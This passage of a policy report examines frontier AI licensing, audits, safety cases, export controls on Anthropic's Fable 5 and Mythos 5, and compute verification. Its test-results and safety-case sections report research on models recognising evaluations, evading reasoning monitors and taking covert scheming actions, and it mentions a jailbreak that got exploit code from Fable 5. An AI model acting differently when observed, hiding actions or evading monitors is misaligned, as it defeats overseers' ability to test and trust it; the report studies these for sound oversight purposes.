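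One weakness of disclosure is that the company writes the account of its own conduct. Two measures in the House would add outside checks. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft with a title on the governance of frontier AI (Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The next month a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, took up part of that draft and proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In an audit, someone outside the company examines its safety claims. An unfavorable audit can embarrass a developer, alarm its insurers or give a prosecutor evidence, but it does not stop a release unless the law requires that.

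An audit's reliability depends heavily on who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. AI audits would be harder to check, because no instrument can provide a true reading to compare with the auditor's report. Still, the finding is a good reason to have a regulator choose the auditors, particularly in an industry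 where they would depend on only a few customers.

Senator Hawley's S. 2938 goes further by having the government do the testing. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would have to start the testing program within 90 days and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The tests would look for loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", which includes deceiving operators or hiding abilities. The text on congress.wiki also mentions "potential nationalization" as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill would punish a developer for refusing the tests, but one that took part and got terrible results could still release its model unless Congress passed something stronger.

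A power to stop models is another way to fill that gap. In July 2026, after a cyberattack involving an OpenAI model, House members introduced an AI "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). According to a Futurism headline, Anthropic lobbied for a power that would apply only to models poised to kill more than 50 people. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same number, but counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

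A developer who needs a license must supply evidence and wait for officials to approve the project. Under a stop power, the project goes ahead unless the government notices the danger, gathers evidence and acts in time. This makes a stop power much cheaper to run and less of a burden on harmless projects. But it is weakest against the risks that most worry supporters of licensing, because an order to withdraw a model achieves little after someone has copied the weights.

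The European Union combines several of these approaches. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 operations. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta did not. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before they release it. They do not have to wait for approval, and neither do other companies, so the Commission can usually block a model only after it is on the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to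 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Test results

Under any of these systems, someone has to decide whether the developer's evidence is convincing. Much of it would come from tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can plan a cyberattack or correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure. Other tests measure what it tends to do, for example by giving it a workplace task in which cheating would help. Capability tests are more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe, because a tester who fails to get an ability out of a model may not have tried hard enough. Users with better prompts, better tools or more patience sometimes succeed later.

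There is also a statistical limit. Suppose testers run 10,000 trials and the model never misbehaves. If its true failure rate were p, it would get through all the trials with probability

(1 − p)^10,000

which is about 5 percent when p is 0.0003. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model fails fewer than three times in 10,000. If customers gave the released model 100 million similar tasks a day, up to 30,000 failures a day would still be consistent with a perfect test. That might be acceptable for rude answers, but not for attempts to copy its own weights to an outside server.

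The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and this assumption is failing. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a system card, or safety document, that disclosed more signs than before that the model knew when it was being tested. Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* that the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

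Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that recognizing a test changes what a model does. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, awareness of a test made covert actions rarer and unawareness made them more common. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested.

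If a model recognizes 80 percent of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 1 percent of the others, reviewers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.2 percent. Customers, whose tasks are real, will see a rate of 1 percent, five times as high. Reviewers could reduce the error by replaying tasks from actual use or by looking inside the model for signs that it suspects a test. But they would not know how much error remained, so a threshold such as 0.5 percent in the department's rules would look more exact than it was.

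### The safety case

No single test can show that a system is safe enough, so many researchers want developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model will not help a novice make a biological weapon", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest step instead of reading through a long list of test scores.

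The method comes from older industries. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Safety rules at the time mostly specified what equipment operators had to install. The public inquiry recommended that operators instead demonstrate to the regulator that their platforms were safe, and in 1992 Britain made these demonstrations, called safety cases, compulsory for offshore installations. The method suits frontier AI in one respect, because the developer knows the system much better than any official who might write a checklist for it.

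*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways for a developer to argue that an AI system is safe. The simplest is to show inability, meaning that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever it does. If the model is no longer that weak, the developer can argue from control, meaning that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model even if it tried to do harm. A stronger claim is that the model is trustworthy and would not try. For systems beyond human understanding, the developer might have to rely on the judgment of another AI system it has reason to trust.

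Under the Act's precursor list, a developer can rely on little except an inability argument, because the test is whether a model *can* help design weapons or deceive people. Inability is the easiest kind of argument to check, but it gets harder to sustain as models become more capable. A department that wanted to approve more capable models would have to accept arguments from control or trustworthiness, and the test-recognition problem affects these differently. Evidence of trustworthiness comes from the model's own conduct, so it can be unreliable if the model behaves well only when observed. A control argument does not rely on the model's goodwill. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a human red team plays the attacker and uses the model to try to steal data past the developer's safeguards. The developer then has to show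 that the red team got the model to try as hard as it could, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that its forecast of the risk is cautious. All three claims are open to dispute, but they give a reviewer specific points to check.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard and was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. An AI developer that has spent billions of dollars on a finished model has a much stronger motive to assume that the model is safe. A department would therefore need staff who could build the argument that the model is unsafe, and not only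 check that each claim has some evidence behind it.

### Security and secret evidence

Reviewers would also judge whether someone could steal the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) set out five levels of protection. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates and many insiders, and the fifth should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. They thought that reaching the fifth level would take at least five years and help from national security agencies. Requiring it for every frontier model would therefore amount to a ban for some time. If the law required only the third level, a determined state could probably steal a licensed model.

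Security can be hard to reconcile with outside review, because the most informative evidence about a model may also help competitors build one. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data that Anthropic had provided. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

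Here a license has a clear advantage over voluntary review or public disclosure. METR saw the data because Anthropic let it. A department with the access described in the Act would not need a company's permission, and it could compare one company's secret figures with another's. Federal employees already face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets, and freedom-of-information law exempts confidential business information. But outside scientists could not check whether the department had read the evidence correctly, and a rejected applicant or a worried citizen would be disputing a decision whose main reasons were secret. The department's files would also be a tempting target, because they would describe the methods and weaknesses of every leading developer in one place.

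### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Critics have objected since 2023 that a license would protect the companies that already have one. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry has more at stake in its regulation than anyone else, so it tends to get rules that serve it, including rules that keep competitors out. Sam Altman invited this suspicion when he called for licensing in his Senate testimony.

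The cost of an application weighs more heavily on smaller projects because it does not grow in proportion to the project. At the H100 speed used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 costs ten times as much. If preparing an application cost $5 million, it would add 36 percent to the cost of the smaller project and under 4 percent to that of the larger one. Delay is also harder on small developers. A large company can live on revenue from its existing products while it waits, but a startup with a single project has to pay its staff while earning nothing.

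Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, offers evidence from a nearby industry on how regulation affects competition. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that in the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology firms for advertising, analytics and similar services. The market for these services became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google gaining share relative to smaller firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the entry of new ones fell by half. A privacy law differs from a licensing law, and the effect in the first study faded within months. But the law applied to large and small firms alike and nobody designed it to help Google, which suggests that regulation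 can benefit incumbents even when nobody intends it to.

Supporters of licensing usually reply that a high threshold exempts small firms. It does exempt university laboratories and companies that build products on other people's models, which would never come near 10^25 operations. It helps less with well-funded newcomers just below the leaders, who matter most to competition. Supporters can argue that these firms already need hundreds of millions of dollars for chips and staff, so a few million more for an application would seldom decide whether they entered. That is plausible if the threshold is 10^26 operations, but much less so if it has to fall every year to keep up with better methods.

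Developers who publish their weights would find it harder to get permission, because they cannot monitor users, fix a fault in every copy or withdraw the model. A department that required any of these would approve closed models and refuse many open ones, even if its rules never mentioned open weights. There may be good safety reasons for that result, but it would also shift business to the companies that sell access to closed models. Open models are a main source of competition for the large companies, and many small companies build on them.

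How much a license would favor established developers depends largely on what it tests. Many American states require a hospital to obtain a "certificate of need" before it builds a new facility, and existing hospitals can often oppose a rival's application by arguing that the area already has enough beds. The federal antitrust agencies have long criticized these laws for protecting incumbents. For AI, the government could instead test only safety, give competitors no right to object, set deadlines for decisions and publish the standard in advance. It could also pay for the tests or reduce the fees for newcomers, as the Food and Drug Administration does when it waives the fee on a small company's first drug application. Established developers would still have the advantage of staff who have been through the process before.

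Not all opponents of the Act make this argument. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objected that banning advances in AI would delay medical breakthroughs, scientific research and price cuts, an objection that would apply even if the ban hurt every company equally. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for confronting the risk but wanted "a more measured approach". Some companies would rather set their own limits, but Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a firm's own tolerance for risk. Incumbents can also profit under voluntary commitments, because without licensing the companies with the most money decide for everyone how much risk to take.

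## Government control of AI releases without a licensing law

No American law requires a license to release an AI model, but in the summer of 2026 the U.S. government decided when two leading AI companies could offer their newest models to the public. Critics call this de facto licensing because the government controls in practice who may release a model. The White House says that companies take part voluntarily.

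### Existing powers that could serve as a license

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys the statutes that a president could use to license AI hardware, the training of frontier models or their release. It concludes that a complete licensing system would need new legislation, but that several existing laws could supply parts of one.

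Export controls have proved the most usable legal tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can require a license for sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. In August 2022, BIS used one to require Nvidia to get a license before selling certain AI chips to China and Russia.

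These rules do not cover a release to Americans, and they generally exempt software that anyone can freely obtain. A developer who publishes model weights might therefore fall outside them. If BIS tried to block publication, the developer could invoke the First Amendment, as others did successfully in the 1990s against export rules on encryption software. The memorandum suggests that the government might have a stronger case with weights, because people cannot read them the way they read source code.

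The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry toward national defense, could affect training more directly. It lets the president require companies to prioritize certain contracts, and it appears to let the president allocate materials and facilities. In theory, the government could allocate AI chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or order other developers to prioritize different work over frontier models. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and using the act to stop production would be very different from its use during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government used it to get masks and ventilators made.

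The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden's 2023 order used that power to make developers report large training runs and safety tests. The order gave officials no authority to refuse a project, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Another provision protects companies from antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, so competitors could lawfully agree to limit their training runs. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and the 2019 renewal ran until September 2025.

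The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could, for example, require an American developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling access overseas. The act would not cover an American company with only American customers. It also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sanctions under the act already cover some cloud services, which export rules traditionally have not. However, the sanctions system has no direct counterpart to the "is informed" letter.

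### The executive order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and held the model back from wide release. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". Developers and officials would choose those partners together. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May had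 allowed 90 days of government access, while some industry officials wanted 14.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what agencies can do under that section. A later clause preserves their powers under other laws, including export controls, so the order does not rule out restrictions on models.

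A voluntary framework can also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to identify the risks. Because the tests measure only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at cyberattacks.

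### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to selected organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for cyber defenders. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person close to the company, the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

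Three days later Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

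The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could do it. If so, attackers could still do the same task with other models after the recall. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government has not published its own evidence.

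The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

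Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". As Spencer Fane points out, the letter has no criteria for doing so and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

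### Whether using a model counts as an export

The first letter cited two powers. One authorizes interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers items at risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for that risk, but it knows of no precedent for using the second power to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

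The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export of the model, although users receive only answers to their prompts, not the weights or source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think BIS does not already have it.

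Commerce could argue that access lets a foreign laboratory take the technology by training its own model on the answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this probably would not persuade a court. Export rules exclude the machine-readable form of a program from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, so the possibility of extraction has not been enough before. Another theory is that some answers, such as instructions for making a restricted item, are themselves controlled technology. But the letter required a license for the models and named no such items.

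Legion Legaltech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later and could now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. If courts never rule on Commerce's authority, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty. It will probably comply first, because willfully violating export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

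Even if the theory is sound, it gives the government only an indirect power to recall a model. The letter still allowed Anthropic to serve American citizens and permanent residents, and the company withdrew the models from the American market only because it could not tell those users from everyone else. After the letter, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to review which foreign nationals could reach such models through their systems. A developer that could verify nationality could keep a model running in the United States, so this power would be much less effective against a model that was dangerous in anyone's hands.

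### GPT-5.6 and the Gold Eagle program

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

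The government then became more involved in choosing early users. Anthropic had picked the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. In July, CNBC reported that the government now had to approve both programs' member lists under a program called Gold Eagle (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

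Early access to a model like Mythos is valuable because it lets an organization find and fix security flaws in its software before attackers get similar tools. A bank or power company denied early access has less time to prepare. Officials have good reason to help choose who gets it, since they may know which systems are most exposed and which applicants have ties to foreign governments. But they would also give some companies an advantage over their competitors, and an excluded company would have no published rule to cite in challenging the decision.

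### The unpublished framework

The administration said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials showed it to representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The framework applied only to closed models, and advisers told the companies that the government would not seek voluntary tests of open-weight models for now.

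That exemption covers open models, which nobody can withdraw after release. If officials have only one chance to examine a model, that chance matters more when the model is open. The exemption may exist because export law is weak against published software, or because the administration wants to encourage American open models.

In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy favored the largest companies, since officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A startup that does not know the standard cannot design its safeguards to meet it or tell its investors how long a review might take. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026)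 listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

The administration has since added a separate agreement on how companies manage risk. On September 30 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for independent audits and internal controls. It is not legally binding, though Duball's report on it is headlined *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On December 3 the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for the four main goals, including an end-of-December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If the companies choose and pay those auditors, the audits will have the same weakness as the pollution audits in Gujarat.

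### Voluntary cooperation or de facto licensing

The White House's order disclaims licensing and does not require any developer to submit a model. In July, the Congressional Research Service also described the order as stopping short of formal licensing. Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies within three weeks, and developers of open models are not subject to the review.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the separate steps together work as a license, because the administration sets the standard, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets access. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a "soft compliance" system, according to Gao. Ji thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security.

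The critics' best evidence comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026). A company that has watched a competitor lose its main product for 18 days is likely to treat a request from the same department as an instruction. De facto licensing is therefore a fair description of the situation for leading developers of closed models with strong hacking abilities.

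This arrangement is still much narrower than the licensing that Sanders and Casar propose, because it takes effect when a developer is about to release a model or has just released one. The order lets developers consult the government about models under development, but they need no permission to train one. Anthropic's American staff could have kept working on a successor to Fable 5 throughout the 18 days. Like any control on release, the arrangement does little about theft or dangerous internal use before a model is released.

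Unlike a building owner, Anthropic had no published code to consult and no board of appeals to hear its case. The NSA's tests are classified, and an earlier government review of Fable 5 did not protect the company from the letter. Export regulations allow appeals to the under secretary who heads BIS, but this letter came from that official's superior. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. That leaves narrower claims, such as that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

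### Favoritism, secrecy and the need for speed

Suspicion of favoritism began with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Department of War designated it a supply chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* reports speculation that the government was targeting the company again. Amazon's role complicated the matter because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also builds competing models. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

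The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against a vendetta, since OpenAI had better relations with the administration. But OpenAI got a request before its launch and could plan around it, while Anthropic got a binding order after its launch and had to cut off paying customers. This difference may exist only because the government learned of the Amazon report after Fable 5 was public. Without seeing the evidence or the standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the difference was justified or political, and an honest official cannot prove the critics wrong.

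On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order. They also asked what would have to happen for the controls to end, and who would decide.

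The argument for acting this way is that an attacker can use a newly discovered bypass within hours, while writing a rule takes months. Even an ordinary export license application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Kessler testified that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through that review, and that this one had not. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because publishing the details of a bypass would teach people to use it, and a developer who knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them.

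If officials believed that Fable 5 was giving the public Mythos-level hacking abilities, the need for speed is a good defense of what they did on the first evening. It is a weaker defense of the next two and a half weeks, when the department had time to state its concern and hear a reply, and it does not explain why the framework was still secret in October. Drug law allows both quick action and review. The Drug Enforcement Administration can immediately suspend a registration if it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety, but it must begin formal proceedings at the same time, in which the registrant can get a hearing and then go to court. A similar rule for AI would let officials switch off a model the same day but require them to defend the decision soon afterwards. Congress could write one into the proposed "kill switch" bill or the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic, which lost its models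 in June, supports a government power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and fair, so it objects mainly to how the government used its power.

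## Inspecting licensed developers, data centers and chips

Once a developer has a permit for a training run, an inspector has to check that the run matches what the developer declared and that no one is using the site's other chips for anything else that needs a permit. Hidden sites are a separate problem for police and intelligence agencies.

Most of the inspection methods come from research on treaties between rival governments. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the scheme that much later work builds on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that rely on the chips themselves, on devices attached to them, and on the people who work with them. A national regulator has an easier job than a treaty inspector because it can order a company to hand over records and usually has no reason to suspect that the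 chip's designer is helping the company cheat.

### Counting the chips

The inspector needs a register of each AI chip's serial number, owner and location. Shavit would start the register at the factory, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Each company that handled a chip on its way to the buyer would sign for it, and the last holder would be responsible if it went missing. Owners would then report resales and broken chips.

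On a visit, the inspector draws serial numbers at random from the register, asks to see those chips and compares the numbers. Matching numbers show that the owner has not secretly sold the chips. The inspector also needs to choose racks at random and look up their chips in the register, since the first check cannot find unregistered chips.

Inspectors have to visit unannounced or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move equipment before they arrive. The register of chips would start with gaps, because companies bought huge numbers of chips before it existed. The regulator would have to rely on owners to declare those chips, and compare their declarations with the manufacturers' sales records.

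### Usage records and electricity

A data center's scheduling software records which job ran on which chips and when. The inspector can use these records to check each chip's time: the hours spent on declared jobs, repairs and idling should add up to the hours in the period. If the developer rents its chips from Microsoft or Google, that company's billing records provide a separate check. A developer that owns its data center controls all of these records, so the inspector needs evidence from outside the software, such as electricity meter readings.

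Based on the H100 figures used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 9.7 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A 20-megawatt site running at full power uses 14.4 gigawatt-hours in 30 days, so a developer that had secretly done such a run there in that time could not plausibly claim the site had been mostly idle.

A developer could, however, claim that its chips had worked inefficiently. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, which can perform 10^26 operations in a month at 40 percent of their maximum speed. The developer claims that they reached only 30 percent and declares a run of 7.5 × 10^25 operations. If they actually reached 40 percent, the developer could have carried out a secret run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations in the same month, and the electricity bill would look much the same. To catch this, the inspector would need to know how efficiently the declared job could have run and how much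 power it should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list both as unsolved research problems.

They also describe network taps, which record the data passing between chips. A tap reveals much more than a meter, and engineers could fit some versions to existing chips. But researchers still have to work out how to use this data to confirm that a group of chips ran only the job its owner declared.

### Interviewing staff

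A secret run at a licensed site needs people to start it, restart it when it crashes and use the result. An inspector can ask several engineers separately what a group of chips was being used for in a particular week, then compare their answers with the job records. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a right to interview staff. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how governments could enforce an international halt to superintelligence development.

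The regulator could also require employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no forbidden work is under way. American law requires the chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies to certify their financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher expects such statements to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheater.

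Interviews need no new technology, so inspectors could begin them as soon as a law took effect. But a small, loyal group may lie convincingly, and polygraphs are little help because scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening. Interviews are probably most useful for helping inspectors decide which records to examine.

### Comparing the model with the declared run

Records and interviews depend on what the company's staff write down or say. Shavit wanted evidence from the training itself and proposed four steps to get it.

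1. At random moments, a chip's firmware, or built-in control software, pauses the work and copies the part of the model weights in the chip's memory. It then computes a *hash* of the copy, a short fingerprint that would change if any number in the copy changed. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps the fingerprint or sends it to a server that the regulator trusts.
2. The developer keeps a *training transcript*. This contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the weights from regular points in the run, known as checkpoints.
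3. The inspector selects chips at random, reads their fingerprints and asks for the transcript of the run that produced each one.
4. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, loads the earlier one of each pair, and repeats the training between them with the recorded data.

The repeated segment passes if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the later checkpoint that the developer recorded, W′ is the inspector's result, the bars measure the distance between them, and ε is a small tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because tiny hardware differences make even honest repetitions drift apart. Once the inspector accepts the transcript, it shows how much compute the run used and what data went in, and the inspector can test the model itself.

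Repeating a few segments is much cheaper than repeating the run. If a run of 10^26 operations had 100,000 equal segments and the inspector repeated 300, the check would take 3 × 10^23 operations, or about $400,000 of chip time at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

False transcripts are hard to rule out. Shavit's scheme adapts a method called proof-of-learning, and other researchers have built fakes that passed the original version. A developer might also break one long run into several short ones and declare each as a separate project below the threshold. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random numbers generated from a short, known seed, so that the inspector can confirm that the run did not continue an earlier one. The developer could also be required to register fingerprints of its data and settings before training, when it cannot yet know what weights a false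 transcript would have to produce.

Registering training data in advance is much harder with reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training. This gap is bigger than it was in 2023 because developers now get so much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning.

*SciCheck* (2026), a later scheme for scientists to check one another's training runs, records fingerprints of the checkpoints on a shared ledger. It then chooses which segments to repeat using a random number generated after the scientist makes the record, so nobody can prepare only the segments that will be checked. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments that training computes at each step, and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment. It does so because exact repetition is difficult with software tuned for speed, and cryptographic proofs of training still take too much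 computation for routine use on large models.

Even a perfect transcript check would not cover every job. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such work from training. Until someone finds one, the regulator would have to exempt some chips from logging, and a developer could try to hide a training run on them.

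### How many chips to check

An inspector does not need to examine every chip. Suppose a developer has diverted 1 percent of a site's chips to a secret run, and the inspector checks 300 at random. Each check has a 99 percent chance of landing on an innocent chip, so the chance of finding at least one misused chip is

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.951

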